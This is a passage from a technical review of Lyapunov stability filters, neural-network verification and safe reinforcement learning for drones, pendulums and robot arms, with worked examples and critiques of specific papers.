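| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 hours | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The new method is faster partly because it runs on a graphics card, while dReal runs only on an ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, the new method took 0.8 seconds for the pendulum, but nearly two hours for the quadrotor and over twelve hours for the arm. Halving the permitted slope of V cut the arm's time on the graphics card to 5.1 hours. Increasing V from two layers to four raised the cart's time to 78 seconds.

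The time grew by a factor of about 38 from four states to six, and by about 68 from six to eight. At those rates, a quadrotor with twelve states would take between one and a half and five years, though this is a crude estimate because the systems differ. RAPTOR would be even harder to verify, because its memory would count as additional state. For a filter, however, an engineer could verify a small controller that does not depend on RAPTOR.

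*Bound propagation*, which carries linear limits through a network layer by layer, can also tighten the bounds. Suppose x lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and the next state is 0.95x, which lies between 0.76 and 0.855. If the program uses only these two ranges, the next state minus x could be anything from −0.14 to +0.055. If it keeps the formula 0.95x until the end, the difference is −0.05x, which is at most −0.04. The formula preserves the link between the present and next states, which a decrease test depends on.

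The tool α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics card. For each ReLU neuron that might switch within a piece, it bounds the neuron's output with one sloping line above and another below, then adjusts the lines to tighten the final bound. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the input region or treats a neuron's on and off cases separately. When Wei and colleagues ran it on their pendulum, it took 4.4 seconds, but on most of their other systems it produced numerical errors instead of bounds for the decrease condition.

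### The Lyapunov benchmark in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes a Lyapunov benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It has 80 tasks, all on the same network, which has six inputs and 275 parameters. The network combines a controller, the Lyapunov function V, and the dynamics of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each task asks whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

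*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on this benchmark. It solved all 80 tasks, proving the conditions in 68 and finding a counterexample in each of the other 12. Its developers had just added a method that discards parts of a region once they are proven safe. They reported that this method cut the running time of Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

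A second tool, Vibecheck, matched this result a year later, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. Two other tools found eight or nine of the counterexamples but verified none of the 68 rings. The time limits averaged about 27 seconds per task, so proofs for a network this small are now fast.

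In these proofs, the drone is modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the usual equations of motion. This removes sines and cosines, which makes verification easier, but a proof then covers the real equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error. Wei and colleagues use the equations themselves for their quadrotor. Their 506-second proof also covers a whole region rather than one ring, so the times are not directly comparable.

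The proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is hard to check. Across the regular benchmarks of 2026, the judges recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one leading tool and 1 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. On the Lyapunov benchmark, two separately written tools agreed on all 68 proofs, which makes an error in those results less likely.

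### How large the certified regions are

A fast proof is of little use if it certifies only a tiny region. For a pendulum, Wei and colleagues certified 72 per cent of the allowed states as forward invariant with a two-layer V and 75 per cent with a four-layer V, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear controller and 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. The advantage was smaller for the wheeled robot, at 62 per cent compared with 51 and 44 per cent for the other two methods.

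Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms of V. After a successful proof, their program tries to extend the certified region without retraining, by verifying one surrounding ring after another until a proof fails. The table gives the average certified area over five training runs, in the units of the two state variables. "Path following" is the task of keeping a vehicle on a circle.

| Form of V | Pendulum, first proof | Pendulum, extended | Path following, first proof | Path following, extended |
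|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On the pendulum, the PLNet certified more than twice the area of any other form of V. On path following, a quadratic V ended with more than twice the PLNet's area, and the whole process took 73 seconds instead of 156. The other neural forms did worse than the quadratic on both systems, so extra flexibility alone did not enlarge the region. Reducing ν from 2 to 1, which forces rounder sublevel sets, nearly tripled the extended area on the pendulum, though this result comes from a single training run.

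In every run on the pendulum, the PLNet needed one round of training and verification, while the ordinary network needed an average of 5.4. In the rejected rounds, the network failed verification even after training and the gradient search, so a low loss on sampled states does not prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold.

Both pendulums are also easy to control because their motors are strong enough to push them upright from any angle. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's motor can deliver about eight times the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal, and Wei and colleagues' motor about one and a half times. A weaker motor would have to swing the pendulum back and forth, and V would have to fall even while the pendulum moved away from upright.

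### Letting V rise for a few steps

Requiring V to fall at every step makes a suitable V hard to find. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use a weaker condition. Let x₀ be the present state and x₁ to x_M the next M states under the controller. There must be weights w₁ to w_M, none negative and with a sum of at least 1, such that

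w₁V(x₁) + … + w_M V(x_M) ≤ (1 − λ)V(x₀).

The weights may depend on the state. If all of the next M values of V exceeded (1 − λ)V(x₀), the left-hand side would too, violating the condition, so at least one value must be no greater than this bound. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of states, at most M steps apart, along which V shrinks towards zero. With M = 1 and w₁ = 1, the condition is the ordinary decrease test.

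This makes it easier to use something that reinforcement learning often produces anyway. Many algorithms learn a *value function* alongside the controller, which estimates the total future reward. In terms of cost, the value J(x) is the sum of all future costs, with each step counting β times as much as the one before, where β is slightly below 1. If ℓ(x) is the cost of the present step, then J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀) + βJ(x₁), so

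J(x₁) = (J(x₀) − ℓ(x₀))/β.

The value function J falls over one step only if the present cost exceeds (1 − β)J(x₀). Suppose the cost for the height-hold drone is p², where p is its height error, and the drone is passing through its target height at speed. The present cost is zero, so with β = 0.99 J rises by 1 per cent, although the drone may be about to settle. Over M steps, J falls if the discounted cost of those steps exceeds (1 − β^M)J(x₀), which can happen even when J does not fall on the first step.

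Long and colleagues show that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, adding a suitable correction to the value function produces a Lyapunov function. For nonlinear systems, they train a neural network to supply the correction. They apply the method to controllers from standard simulated reinforcement learning tasks. They also train controllers and certificates jointly, and obtain larger certified regions with the multi-step condition than with the one-step condition.

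The weaker condition is harder to use in a filter. It applies to a fixed controller, since V at later states depends on commands that the controller has not yet issued. A filter would have to simulate M steps before accepting one command and ensure that the machine could complete that plan or a better one. V may also rise between the low points, so a sublevel set need not be forward invariant. The designer has to bound those rises separately before relying on V to keep the machine away from an obstacle.

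### Checking only the states that the machine visits

Proofs over a region take more computation as states are added, but evaluating V at one state takes a fraction of a millisecond for a network of a few hundred parameters. One alternative is therefore to skip the proof and check the decrease test only along the machine's actual path. If V is positive away from the goal and every command passes, the exponential bound on V holds for that path, as far as the model is accurate. A PLNet guarantees that V is positive away from the goal without any search.

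There is still no proof that the next state will have a command that passes the test. For example, the drone with the acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared starts four metres too high, sinking at 2 metres per second, and the learned controller always commands zero acceleration. At α = 0.5, that command passes for 1.3 seconds because the drone is approaching its target. After that, the filter adds the smallest upward acceleration that passes the test.

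At 1.9 seconds, the drone is a quarter of a metre above its target and still sinking at 1.6 metres per second. Every earlier command passed the test, but the test now requires an acceleration of more than 1 metre per second squared, and no available command passes. Checking the available-action condition in advance would have given a warning about this start, where V is 12. From any start with V at or below 1.3, the same filter always has a passing command.

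Passing every check on past flights is also weak evidence that the Lyapunov conditions will hold on other flights. A gust can push the machine into a state that no earlier flight visited, where training may have left V violating those conditions. Checking during operation can detect the violation, but recovery may then depend on a backup controller.

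## Filtering stored controllers and retrieved manoeuvres

If a learned system only chooses among a fixed set of controllers, engineers can do much of the stability checking before the machine runs. They prove that every controller in the set lowers the same Lyapunov function, so the system can switch among them in any order and remain stable. Other systems store single manoeuvres from past flights and retrieve those that seem to fit the current scene. Success on a past flight doesn't prove that a manoeuvre will be stable now, so the software has to test it at the moment of use.

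### Why a shared Lyapunov function permits any switching order

Take two controllers for the height-hold drone, u = −p − v and the firmer u = −2p − 2v. With V = p² + pv + v², the first gives V′ = −V, and the second gives

V′ = −2p² − 4pv − 3v².

To compare this with the required rate of α = 0.5, add 0.5V and complete the square:

V′ + 0.5V = −1.5(p + 1.17v)² − 0.46v².

The right-hand side is never positive, so V′ ≤ −0.5V whichever controller is running, which makes V a *common Lyapunov function* for the two controllers. A switch instantly changes the command but not the drone's height or speed, so V does not jump. The bound V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−0.5t) therefore holds for any sequence of switches, even if the controller is chosen at random every millisecond.

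Switching between controllers can make the drone unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose the drone has a soft controller, u = −p − 0.2v, and a stiff one, u = −4p − 0.2v. Under either one alone, the drone oscillates around its target, and the swings shrink by roughly a tenth every second. Now suppose the software uses the soft controller while the drone moves away from its target and the stiff one while it returns. Starting at rest one metre too high, the drone passes its target height at 1.84 metres per second under the stiff controller. The soft controller then brakes so weakly that the drone travels 1.59 metres past the target before it stops. Each swing is 59 per cent larger than the last, and after five swings, or about 11 seconds, the drone is 10 metres from its target.

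These two controllers cannot have a common Lyapunov function, because such a function would have confined the drone to a bounded region. Each has its own, but either controller's function can rise while the other controller runs. One remedy is a minimum *dwell time*. If the software had to keep each controller for at least four seconds, the decay between switches would outweigh these rises, and the drone would return to its target. A common Lyapunov function makes such a rule unnecessary, which helps in reinforcement learning, where the program explores by trying options at random.

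When each controller i gives a linear system x′ = Aᵢx, the controllers have a common quadratic function V = xᵀPx if a single matrix P makes xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x negative for every i and every nonzero state x. A standard solver can search for P. The condition is harder to satisfy when the controllers differ widely, but controllers without a common quadratic V may still share a V of another form.

### A learner that can only lower V

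Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built learning systems on this principle. Let T be a set of goal states and V a function that is positive everywhere outside T. Suppose every available action either takes the machine into T or lowers V by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then, however the learner chooses among these actions, the machine must enter T within V/Δ steps, rounded up, where V is taken at the starting state. Otherwise V would have fallen to zero or below at a state outside T, where it is positive.

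They proved a weaker result for machines subject to random disturbances. If V has an upper limit and each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering V by Δ, the machine reaches T with probability 1. The chance that it is still outside T shrinks exponentially with time, but the time it takes to arrive has no guaranteed upper limit.

Perkins and Barto ran one of their tests on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, which could exert at most 22.5 per cent of the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Such a motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Let E be the pendulum's energy, in units where it is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Perkins and Barto used V = 2 − E. E changes at a rate equal to the torque times the angular velocity, so pushing in the direction of motion lowers V. Once E reaches 2, the motor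 can switch off, and the pendulum coasts towards the upright position.

As with Tedrake's pendulum, the energy cannot change at the instant the pendulum stops at the end of a swing, so Perkins and Barto measured the drop in V over a whole one-second action. Their controllers also halve the torque near angles where it would balance gravity, so the pendulum cannot stay there at almost zero speed. Together, these two choices ensure that every action lowers V by at least a fixed amount.

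The experiment compared four learners that differed in the controllers available to them. Each trained for 20,000 trials in 25 independent runs, with a test after every trial. In the first three rows of the table, the motor switched off automatically at E = 2.

| Controllers available | Goal reached, first ten tests | Average time, first ten tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
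|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always lower V | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Timed out at 900 s |
| Constant torques only | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, without automatic switch-off | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Timed out |

Only the first learner reached the goal in every test. The second had the same two controllers, which lower the Lyapunov function V, but it could also choose actions that might not. During training it chose at random one time in ten, so it regularly used a controller that lowers V, and it always reached the goal. In tests without random choices, some of its runs never reached the goal. A library therefore guarantees reaching the goal only if every option in it lowers V.

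The restriction made the trained learner 12 per cent slower than the least restricted learner. The fastest policies sometimes push against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner. This briefly reduces the pendulum's energy, so a rule that V must always fall excludes such pushes.

Perkins and Barto also simulated a three-joint robot arm with five controllers, only one of which was proven to always lower V. They wrapped each of the other four in a stability filter, with the proven controller as backup. The filter sends the wrapped controller's command to the arm if V is at least 0.1 and the command lowers V by at least 0.1 per second. Otherwise, it sends the proven controller's command.

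The worst test run scored 244,510 without the wrapping and 2,412 with it, on a scale that combines distance from the goal with motor effort (lower is better). After training, the average score was 284 without the wrapping and 320 with it, compared with 434 for the proven controller alone. The restricted learner thus kept about three quarters of the unrestricted learner's improvement while avoiding its worst failures. These were simulations with known equations of motion, and Perkins and Barto acknowledge that finding a suitable V may not be easy.

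### Eighty-one settings for a quadrotor

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to a simulated quadrotor. Its state has 14 numbers. Twelve are errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) along three axes, and the other two are the heading and its rate of change. The flight software uses the equations of motion to calculate motor commands that cancel the nonlinear terms. The errors then follow a linear equation, and feedback gains determine how fast they shrink.

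The library contains 81 sets of gains, which combine three speeds of response on each of the three axes with three settings for the heading. A solver found one matrix P that works for all of them. A neural network then learned to select one set every tenth of a second. Nothing checks its selection in flight, and the reward contains no penalty for unsafe states, because in the model every selection is safe.

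While the drone follows a moving path, V need not fall all the way to zero. Let x be the vector of 14 errors, and let s be the size of the fourth derivative of the planned position. Tsai and colleagues prove that

V′ ≤ −c₁‖x‖² + c₂s²

for positive numbers c₁ and c₂ that are the same for every set of gains. When the errors are large, the first term dominates and V falls. A sufficiently large sublevel set is therefore forward invariant under any switching order, and they chose one that fits inside their limits on the errors. The proof assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits, and states where the cancellation works. It does not cover obstacles or any other limit that the 14 errors leave out.

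Ordinary test flights covered little of this set because they began with V at or below about 0.1 per cent of its limit. Tsai and colleagues therefore added 700 simulated flights that began with V at 5 to 90 per cent of the limit. They tested seven policies from 100 starting states each: one fixed set of gains, five trained networks and a program that switched at random. V stayed within the limit in every flight.

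This result follows from the proof if its assumptions hold, so the flights are more useful as a check on those assumptions. The simulator used nonlinear dynamics, and even from starts near the boundary, no motor reached its limit and the cancellation never came close to failing. But Tsai and colleagues do not present these sampled flights as proof that the assumptions hold throughout the set.

In the main task, the drone had to fly a little over a metre and then hover. The trained networks had an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, 17.93 per cent lower than the 13.3 millimetres for the middle set of gains. In 40 new scenarios, the reduction was 18.65 per cent. Raising the minimum time between switches from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds cut the number of switches by 46 per cent, and the error was still 16.59 per cent lower than with the middle gains.

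The improvement of 2.4 millimetres was consistent across scenarios, but its cause is less clear. Tsai and colleagues chose the middle set of gains in advance, so it may not be the best of the 81 sets. Another fixed set might match the networks' hovering accuracy without any switching.

They also trained networks on a second library with a wider range of gains. Each set of gains is stable by itself, but the solver found no common P. The table gives the percentage of flights that stayed within physical limits on height, tilt and sideways distance, followed by the percentage that reached the target on time.

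| Condition | Middle set of gains | Network, certified library | Network, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor readings 60 ms late | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| Wind of 1.5 m/s, model errors, noise and 60 ms delay | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

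Under ideal conditions, the lack of a common V made no visible difference. When readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the uncertified library stayed within the physical limits in only 2 per cent of flights, compared with 100 per cent for the certified one. Most of the unsafe flights still reached the target on time, so they broke a limit elsewhere.

The common Lyapunov function may not explain this difference, because the proof does not cover late readings and the two libraries also differ in how aggressive they are. The fastest response in the uncertified library is 60 per cent faster than the middle one, compared with 20 per cent in the certified library, and fast controllers generally tolerate less delay. The failures could therefore come from the high gains, the switching between very different gains, or both. Flying the uncertified library's fastest set without switching would help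 to separate these explanations.

With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe, not even those that used the certified library. The certified network had no general advantage under other disturbances. In a wind of 2 metres per second, it arrived on time less often than the middle set of gains. Among flights that arrived and stayed at the target, its hover error was about 27 per cent larger than that of the middle set when the model was wrong.

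### Retrieving manoeuvres from past flights

A stored controller responds to the present state, so one proof can cover a whole region, whereas a stored manoeuvre is a single command that worked in one past scene, where the other aircraft were in slightly different places. *Event-Centric World Modeling with Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Embodied Decision-Making* (Fan, 2026) describes ERA (event, retrieve, act), a system that retrieves such manoeuvres for a simulated drone and applies a decrease test to them.

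1. The software lists the nearby aircraft, or intruders, with their positions and velocities relative to the drone. It adds the drone's own velocity and the direction of its destination.
2. A neural network called the *encoder* converts the list into a vector z, the *code* for the scene. The order of the list does not affect the code.
3. A search finds the five stored codes closest to z, each paired with the manoeuvre that the drone flew in that scene.
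4. For each manoeuvre a, a linear model predicts the next code as Ψz + Γa, where Ψ and Γ are matrices learned from data. The filter discards the manoeuvre unless ‖Ψz + Γa‖² < ‖z‖². This is a decrease test with V = ‖z‖².
5. The software groups the remaining manoeuvres by direction. It selects the group with the greatest total weight, where closer matches count for more, and averages the manoeuvres within that group.

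The grouping keeps left and right turns from cancelling each other, the danger that Jäger and colleagues point out for averaged commands.

ERA's memory began with 27,075 entries from collision-free flights by an expert program, which steers as if the destination attracted the drone and the intruders repelled it. ERA then added more entries as it continued learning in simulated flights.

An early version of the paper reported a 100 per cent success rate and no collisions, but over only five training episodes. The latest version has a broader benchmark with several competing controllers. The table compares them with ERA after 100 episodes of further training. "Safe progress" is what Fan calls the success rate. It scores individual steps rather than completed flights, and the safe progress, warning and collision rates add up to 100 per cent.

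| Controller | Safe progress, medium / extreme | Collision rate, medium / extreme | Destination reached, medium / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 53.2% / 24.6% | 5.0% / 13.4% | 70% / 50% |
| Expert program | 60.2% / 16.8% | 0% / 1.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Network that imitates the expert | 52.6% / 13.5% | 4.2% / 14.7% | 30% / 50% |
| Optimiser that plans ahead at every step | 32.7% / 3.2% | 3.5% / 9.3% | 100% / 100% |
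| Reinforcement learning | 20.0% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 2.3% | 100% / 100% |

ERA had the best safe-progress score at extreme difficulty, but its collision rate was seven times the expert program's, and it reached its destination in only half of the flights. The arrival figures are rough because each condition had about ten flights. Even so, the differences in collision rate are too large to support a claim that the filter makes the drone safe.

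Further training increased ERA's collision rate, even though the decrease test is part of the controller at every stage. After 700 episodes, the rate had risen from 1.6 to 9.1 per cent at medium difficulty and from 2.3 to 16.6 per cent at extreme difficulty. Fan attributes the remaining collisions to scenes that have no close match in memory. That may explain individual failures, but the memory grew to 49,545 entries over the same period without reducing the rate.

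None of Fan's comparisons removes the decrease test, so the test's contribution to these results is unknown. Removing a training term that should keep the codes consistent with the drone's motion left all the reported rates unchanged to four decimal places, so the term apparently had no effect on the drone's flights. Removing the grouping step reduced safe progress to 40.1 per cent at medium difficulty and 9.8 per cent at extreme difficulty, but the drone reached its destination in every flight.

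The test is at least fast. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suitable for a drone, it took 0.556 of the 7.649 milliseconds needed for a complete decision. Searching the memory took 2.546 milliseconds. The system can therefore make about 130 decisions a second, not counting the time cameras and other sensors need to detect the intruders.

### What a shrinking code proves

For the height-hold drone, a small V means that the drone is close to its target and moving slowly. In ERA, V is the squared length of a code that a neural network produced, so a falling V indicates improving safety only if shorter codes correspond to safer scenes.

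The first difficulty, a mathematical one, is that Fan's condition allows a code to grow before it shrinks. Fan requires the *spectral radius* of Ψ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, to be below 1. This guarantees only that repeated multiplication by Ψ eventually shrinks every code towards zero. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, but it turns z = (0, 1) into (1, 0.9), which raises V from 1 to 1.81. V keeps rising until step 9, when it reaches about 15, and first falls below 1 at step 35.

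For V to fall at every step without any manoeuvre, the largest *singular value* of Ψ must be below 1. This is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Fan also states this stronger condition, and the training program enforces it after each update by reducing any singular value that is too large. V then falls as required, but because ‖Ψz‖ < ‖z‖ for every scene, the command a = 0 always passes the filter's test, even when the drone must manoeuvre to avoid being hit by an intruder.

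The test can also reject a necessary swerve. If a manoeuvre passes, Ψz + Γa and Ψz are both shorter than z, so their difference, Γa, must be shorter than 2‖z‖. When the code is short, only manoeuvres with a small predicted effect on it can pass. This is sensible if short codes mean safe scenes, but if a dangerous scene has a short code, the filter may discard the manoeuvre that would avoid a collision.

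The test also cannot detect a bad average of manoeuvres, so only the grouping step protects the drone from flying one. The predicted next code is linear in the manoeuvre, so the prediction for an average is the average of the predictions, which is no longer than the longest of them. If a hard left turn and a hard right turn both pass, flying straight ahead between them passes too.

The training does not ensure that scenes with short codes are safe. One part of it makes the distance between two codes match the physical difference between their scenes. But adding the same vector to every code can change which scene has the shortest code without changing any of these distances, so the distances cannot determine which scenes count as close to the goal.

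In the worst case, the test would favour manoeuvres that lead towards a collision. Suppose the code is the position of a single intruder relative to the drone. Distances between codes then match the differences between scenes perfectly, and V is the squared distance to the intruder. With the intruder 10 metres ahead and Ψ = 0.99I, where I is the identity matrix, the model predicts a distance of 9.9 metres if the drone does nothing. Retreating half a metre per step gives 10.4 metres and fails the test, while advancing half a metre gives 9.4 metres and passes. There is no evidence that Fan's encoder behaves this way, but matching distances between codes to differences between scenes would not prevent it.

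The argument that a falling V confines the machine also requires V to keep falling from each step to the next. When a new intruder comes into range, the list of aircraft changes and the length of the code can jump to any value. New intruders keep arriving in Fan's benchmark, so V could rise even with a perfect prediction of how the present intruders will move.

The test keeps the predicted code from growing, but nothing yet connects the code's length to the distance between the drone and another aircraft. A safety guarantee would require proof that every code below a certain length belongs to a scene with enough separation. It would also require a bound on the linear model's error and a way to account for new arrivals. In the latest version, Fan fairly describes the filter as "Lyapunov-inspired".

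### Choosing among imagined trajectories

A system can also use a Lyapunov condition to choose examples for a controller to follow. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) does this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer learns only from recorded data, so it may behave badly when the real environment differs from the recordings.

In operation, the transformer generates several imagined trajectories. The software selects those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition and gives segments of them back to the transformer as a prompt, which influences its next actions without changing its weights. Han and colleagues report fewer failures and lower safety costs on two sets of simulated benchmarks, with equal or better rewards.

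Like ERA, this method selects from candidates by a Lyapunov condition, but the selected trajectories serve as advice. The network can still issue a command that raises V, and the method as described does not block it. The method also checks the condition on motions that the network imagined, so if the network misjudges an unfamiliar environment, an imagined trajectory may satisfy the condition while the real one would not.

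### Connecting codes to visible failures

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) also filter actions with a learned code, but they connect the code to failures that people can see in images. Their reachability test checks whether the robot can still avoid failure. It neither requires a Lyapunov function to decrease nor brings the robot to a goal.

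Their method first trains a *world model*, a network that converts camera images into a code z and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier then learns from images labelled safe or unsafe. Its output ℓ(z) should be negative when the image shows a failure, such as sweets spilling out of a bag, and positive otherwise. From these two parts, the program computes a safety value S. When the world model's predictions are not random, S satisfies

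S(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ S(z⁺)},

where z⁺ is the predicted code after action a. In words, S is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter, now or later, if it always chooses the best action. If S is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The filter lets the original controller act while S is positive and switches to the best available action once S reaches zero.

This can detect a coming failure that a check for present failures would miss. In one test, a simulated car must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car moves at 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it can no longer avoid the obstacle once it is within about half a metre of the edge. At that point ℓ is still positive, but S should be negative.

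This problem is simple enough to solve exactly on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the learned filter against the right answer. They trained the world model on images and the car's heading from 2,000 trajectories with random actions. The resulting monitor was almost as accurate as one that learned from the car's exact position. ERA has no comparable test of whether a short code corresponds to a safe scene.

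Across their quantitative experiments, Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for the safety monitor, where 1 would mean no missed detections or false alarms. The filter also reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an imitation-learned policy. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements to keep an open bag of sweets from spilling. A barrier function for this kind of failure would be hard to write by hand.

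The evidence is still empirical. In the car experiment, the code has 544 numbers, far too many to calculate S exactly, so reinforcement learning approximates it. The program limits imagined trajectories to 25 steps during this calculation because longer ones may drift away from the training data. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and classifier. The filter may classify a hazard that never appeared in those data as safe.

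UNISafe, a later filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, addresses unfamiliar scenes by treating uncertainty as a hazard. It estimates the uncertainty of each world-model prediction and calibrates a threshold above which predictions are treated as unreliable. It then uses a reachability calculation to steer the robot away from known failures and from states where the uncertainty would exceed that threshold. This helps only when the estimated uncertainty rises in unfamiliar scenes, because the filter would still miss wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

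## Errors in the model of the dynamics

A stability filter checks how V would change according to its model. The real change also depends on forces that the model may leave out, such as wind, drag or an uneven motor. For the height-hold drone, let d be the acceleration that these forces add:

p′ = v,  v′ = u + d.

The drone is motionless and one metre too high, and α = 0.5, so the continuous test is u ≤ −0.5. A command of −0.6 passes, but if an updraught adds d = 0.7, the drone accelerates upwards at 0.1 metres per second squared. V then rises at a rate of 0.1, although the filter predicted a fall at a rate of 0.6.

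Stability theorems about learned models have the same limitation. In LC-SAC, Kushwaha and Biron extend the state with functions of itself, fit a linear model to data, and derive V from that model. They prove that satisfying the Lyapunov constraint stabilises the fitted model. This guarantee extends to the real machine only if the fit is accurate enough, and they do not establish how accurate it must be.

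### A margin for the worst disturbance

Suppose an engineer can guarantee that |d| never exceeds some number δ. The disturbance adds bd to V′, where b = p + 2v as before, and this is at most |p + 2v|δ. The *robust decrease test* adds that worst case to the prediction:

a + bu + |p + 2v|δ ≤ −αV.

If an unknown vector w with ‖w‖ ≤ δ can enter every equation of the model, it adds ∇V·w to V′, which is at most ‖∇V‖δ. The general test is therefore

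a + b·u + ‖∇V‖δ ≤ −αV.

The drone needs a smaller margin than ‖∇V‖δ because the disturbance enters only the speed equation, so the margin depends only on the slope of V with respect to speed.

If every action passes the robust test, V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt) holds for any disturbance within the bound, even one that changes constantly. The margin does not depend on u, so the actions that pass still form a half-space, and the projection formula still works with c reduced by the margin. For the motionless drone, the test becomes u ≤ −0.6 when δ = 0.1 and u ≤ −1.2 when δ = 0.7.

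The drone must now hold some of its acceleration in reserve. When it could use its full 1 metre per second squared to lower V, a passing action existed wherever V ≤ 1.3. With δ = 0.1, only 0.9 metres per second squared is available for this, and the region shrinks to V ≤ 1.05. With δ = 0.5 it shrinks to about V ≤ 0.32, and with δ = 1 it contains only the goal.

The robust test also causes problems close to the goal. With δ = 0.1, a motionless drone one centimetre above or below the goal must accelerate towards it at 0.105 metres per second squared or more. The filter could therefore switch the commanded acceleration between up and down many times a second over movements of a centimetre, so practical designs usually give up exact convergence.

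### What the ordinary test still guarantees

A filter without the margin still limits how far a disturbance can push the drone. If every action passes the ordinary test, then

V′ ≤ −αV + |p + 2v|δ.

Since (p + 2v)² = 4V − 3p², the factor |p + 2v| is at most 2√V, so V′ ≤ −αV + 2δ√V. V therefore decreases whenever it exceeds 4δ²/α², which is 0.16 for δ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Below this threshold V may increase, so the drone ends up within about 46 centimetres of its target height instead of converging to it.

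This is a worst-case figure. If a steady updraught of 0.1 acts on the drone and the controller always issues the weakest command that passes the filter, the drone settles 20 centimetres too high, where V is 0.04.

Writing s for √V turns the inequality into s′ ≤ −(α/2)s + δ, and solving it gives

√V(t) ≤ √V(0)e^(−αt/2) + 2δ/α.

The first term depends on where the drone starts and fades over time. The second depends on the size of the disturbance and is zero when there is none. A system with a bound like this is *input-to-state stable*, where "input" means the disturbance. Halving δ halves the second term, so a small model error has a small effect.

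This argument fails if the state can leave the region where some action always passes the filter. For the drone with limited motors, that region ends at V = 1.3, so the threshold 4δ²/α² must stay below 1.3, which requires δ to be less than about 0.28.

Some model errors, such as those from linearisation, shrink as the drone nears its target. If |d| ≤ k√V, then V′ ≤ −(α − 2k)V, so the drone still converges to the target as long as k is below α/2, but more slowly.

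Wei and colleagues require their learned Lyapunov functions to pass the robust test everywhere outside a small ball that their proofs exclude. The final bound on the state is somewhat larger than this ball, because the machine may drift anywhere in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball. For the height-hold V, that set extends to √3 times the ball's radius.

Wei and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a small oscillating torque and some friction that the model left out. Together these came to at most 0.4 newton-metres, under 3 per cent of what the motor could deliver. Starting from 200 points on the boundary of the certified region, the pendulum took 9.7 seconds on average to settle within a distance of 0.05 of the goal. This is much closer than the proof guarantees, since it covers only states more than 0.3 away, but the disturbances were mild. A standard linear controller took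 11.4 seconds to settle, and the method of Chang and colleagues took 8.5. The new controller used the least control effort, 28 per cent less than the linear one.

### When actions are weaker or stronger than expected

A weak battery or a damaged propeller changes the effect of every command, so the resulting error grows with the command itself. Let the real motion be v′ = (1 + ρ)u + d, where |ρ| is at most κ. The robust test becomes

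a + bu + |b|(κ|u| + δ) ≤ −αV.

For the motionless drone with κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the weakest passing command is −0.86 instead of −0.6. A harder push needs a larger margin, but the push grows faster than the margin as long as κ is below 1. If κ is 1 or more, the command might do nothing or act in reverse, so no push is guaranteed to work. With several actuators, the margin depends on the length of the command vector, so the set of passing commands has a curved boundary. The filter must then solve a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder than a quadratic program.

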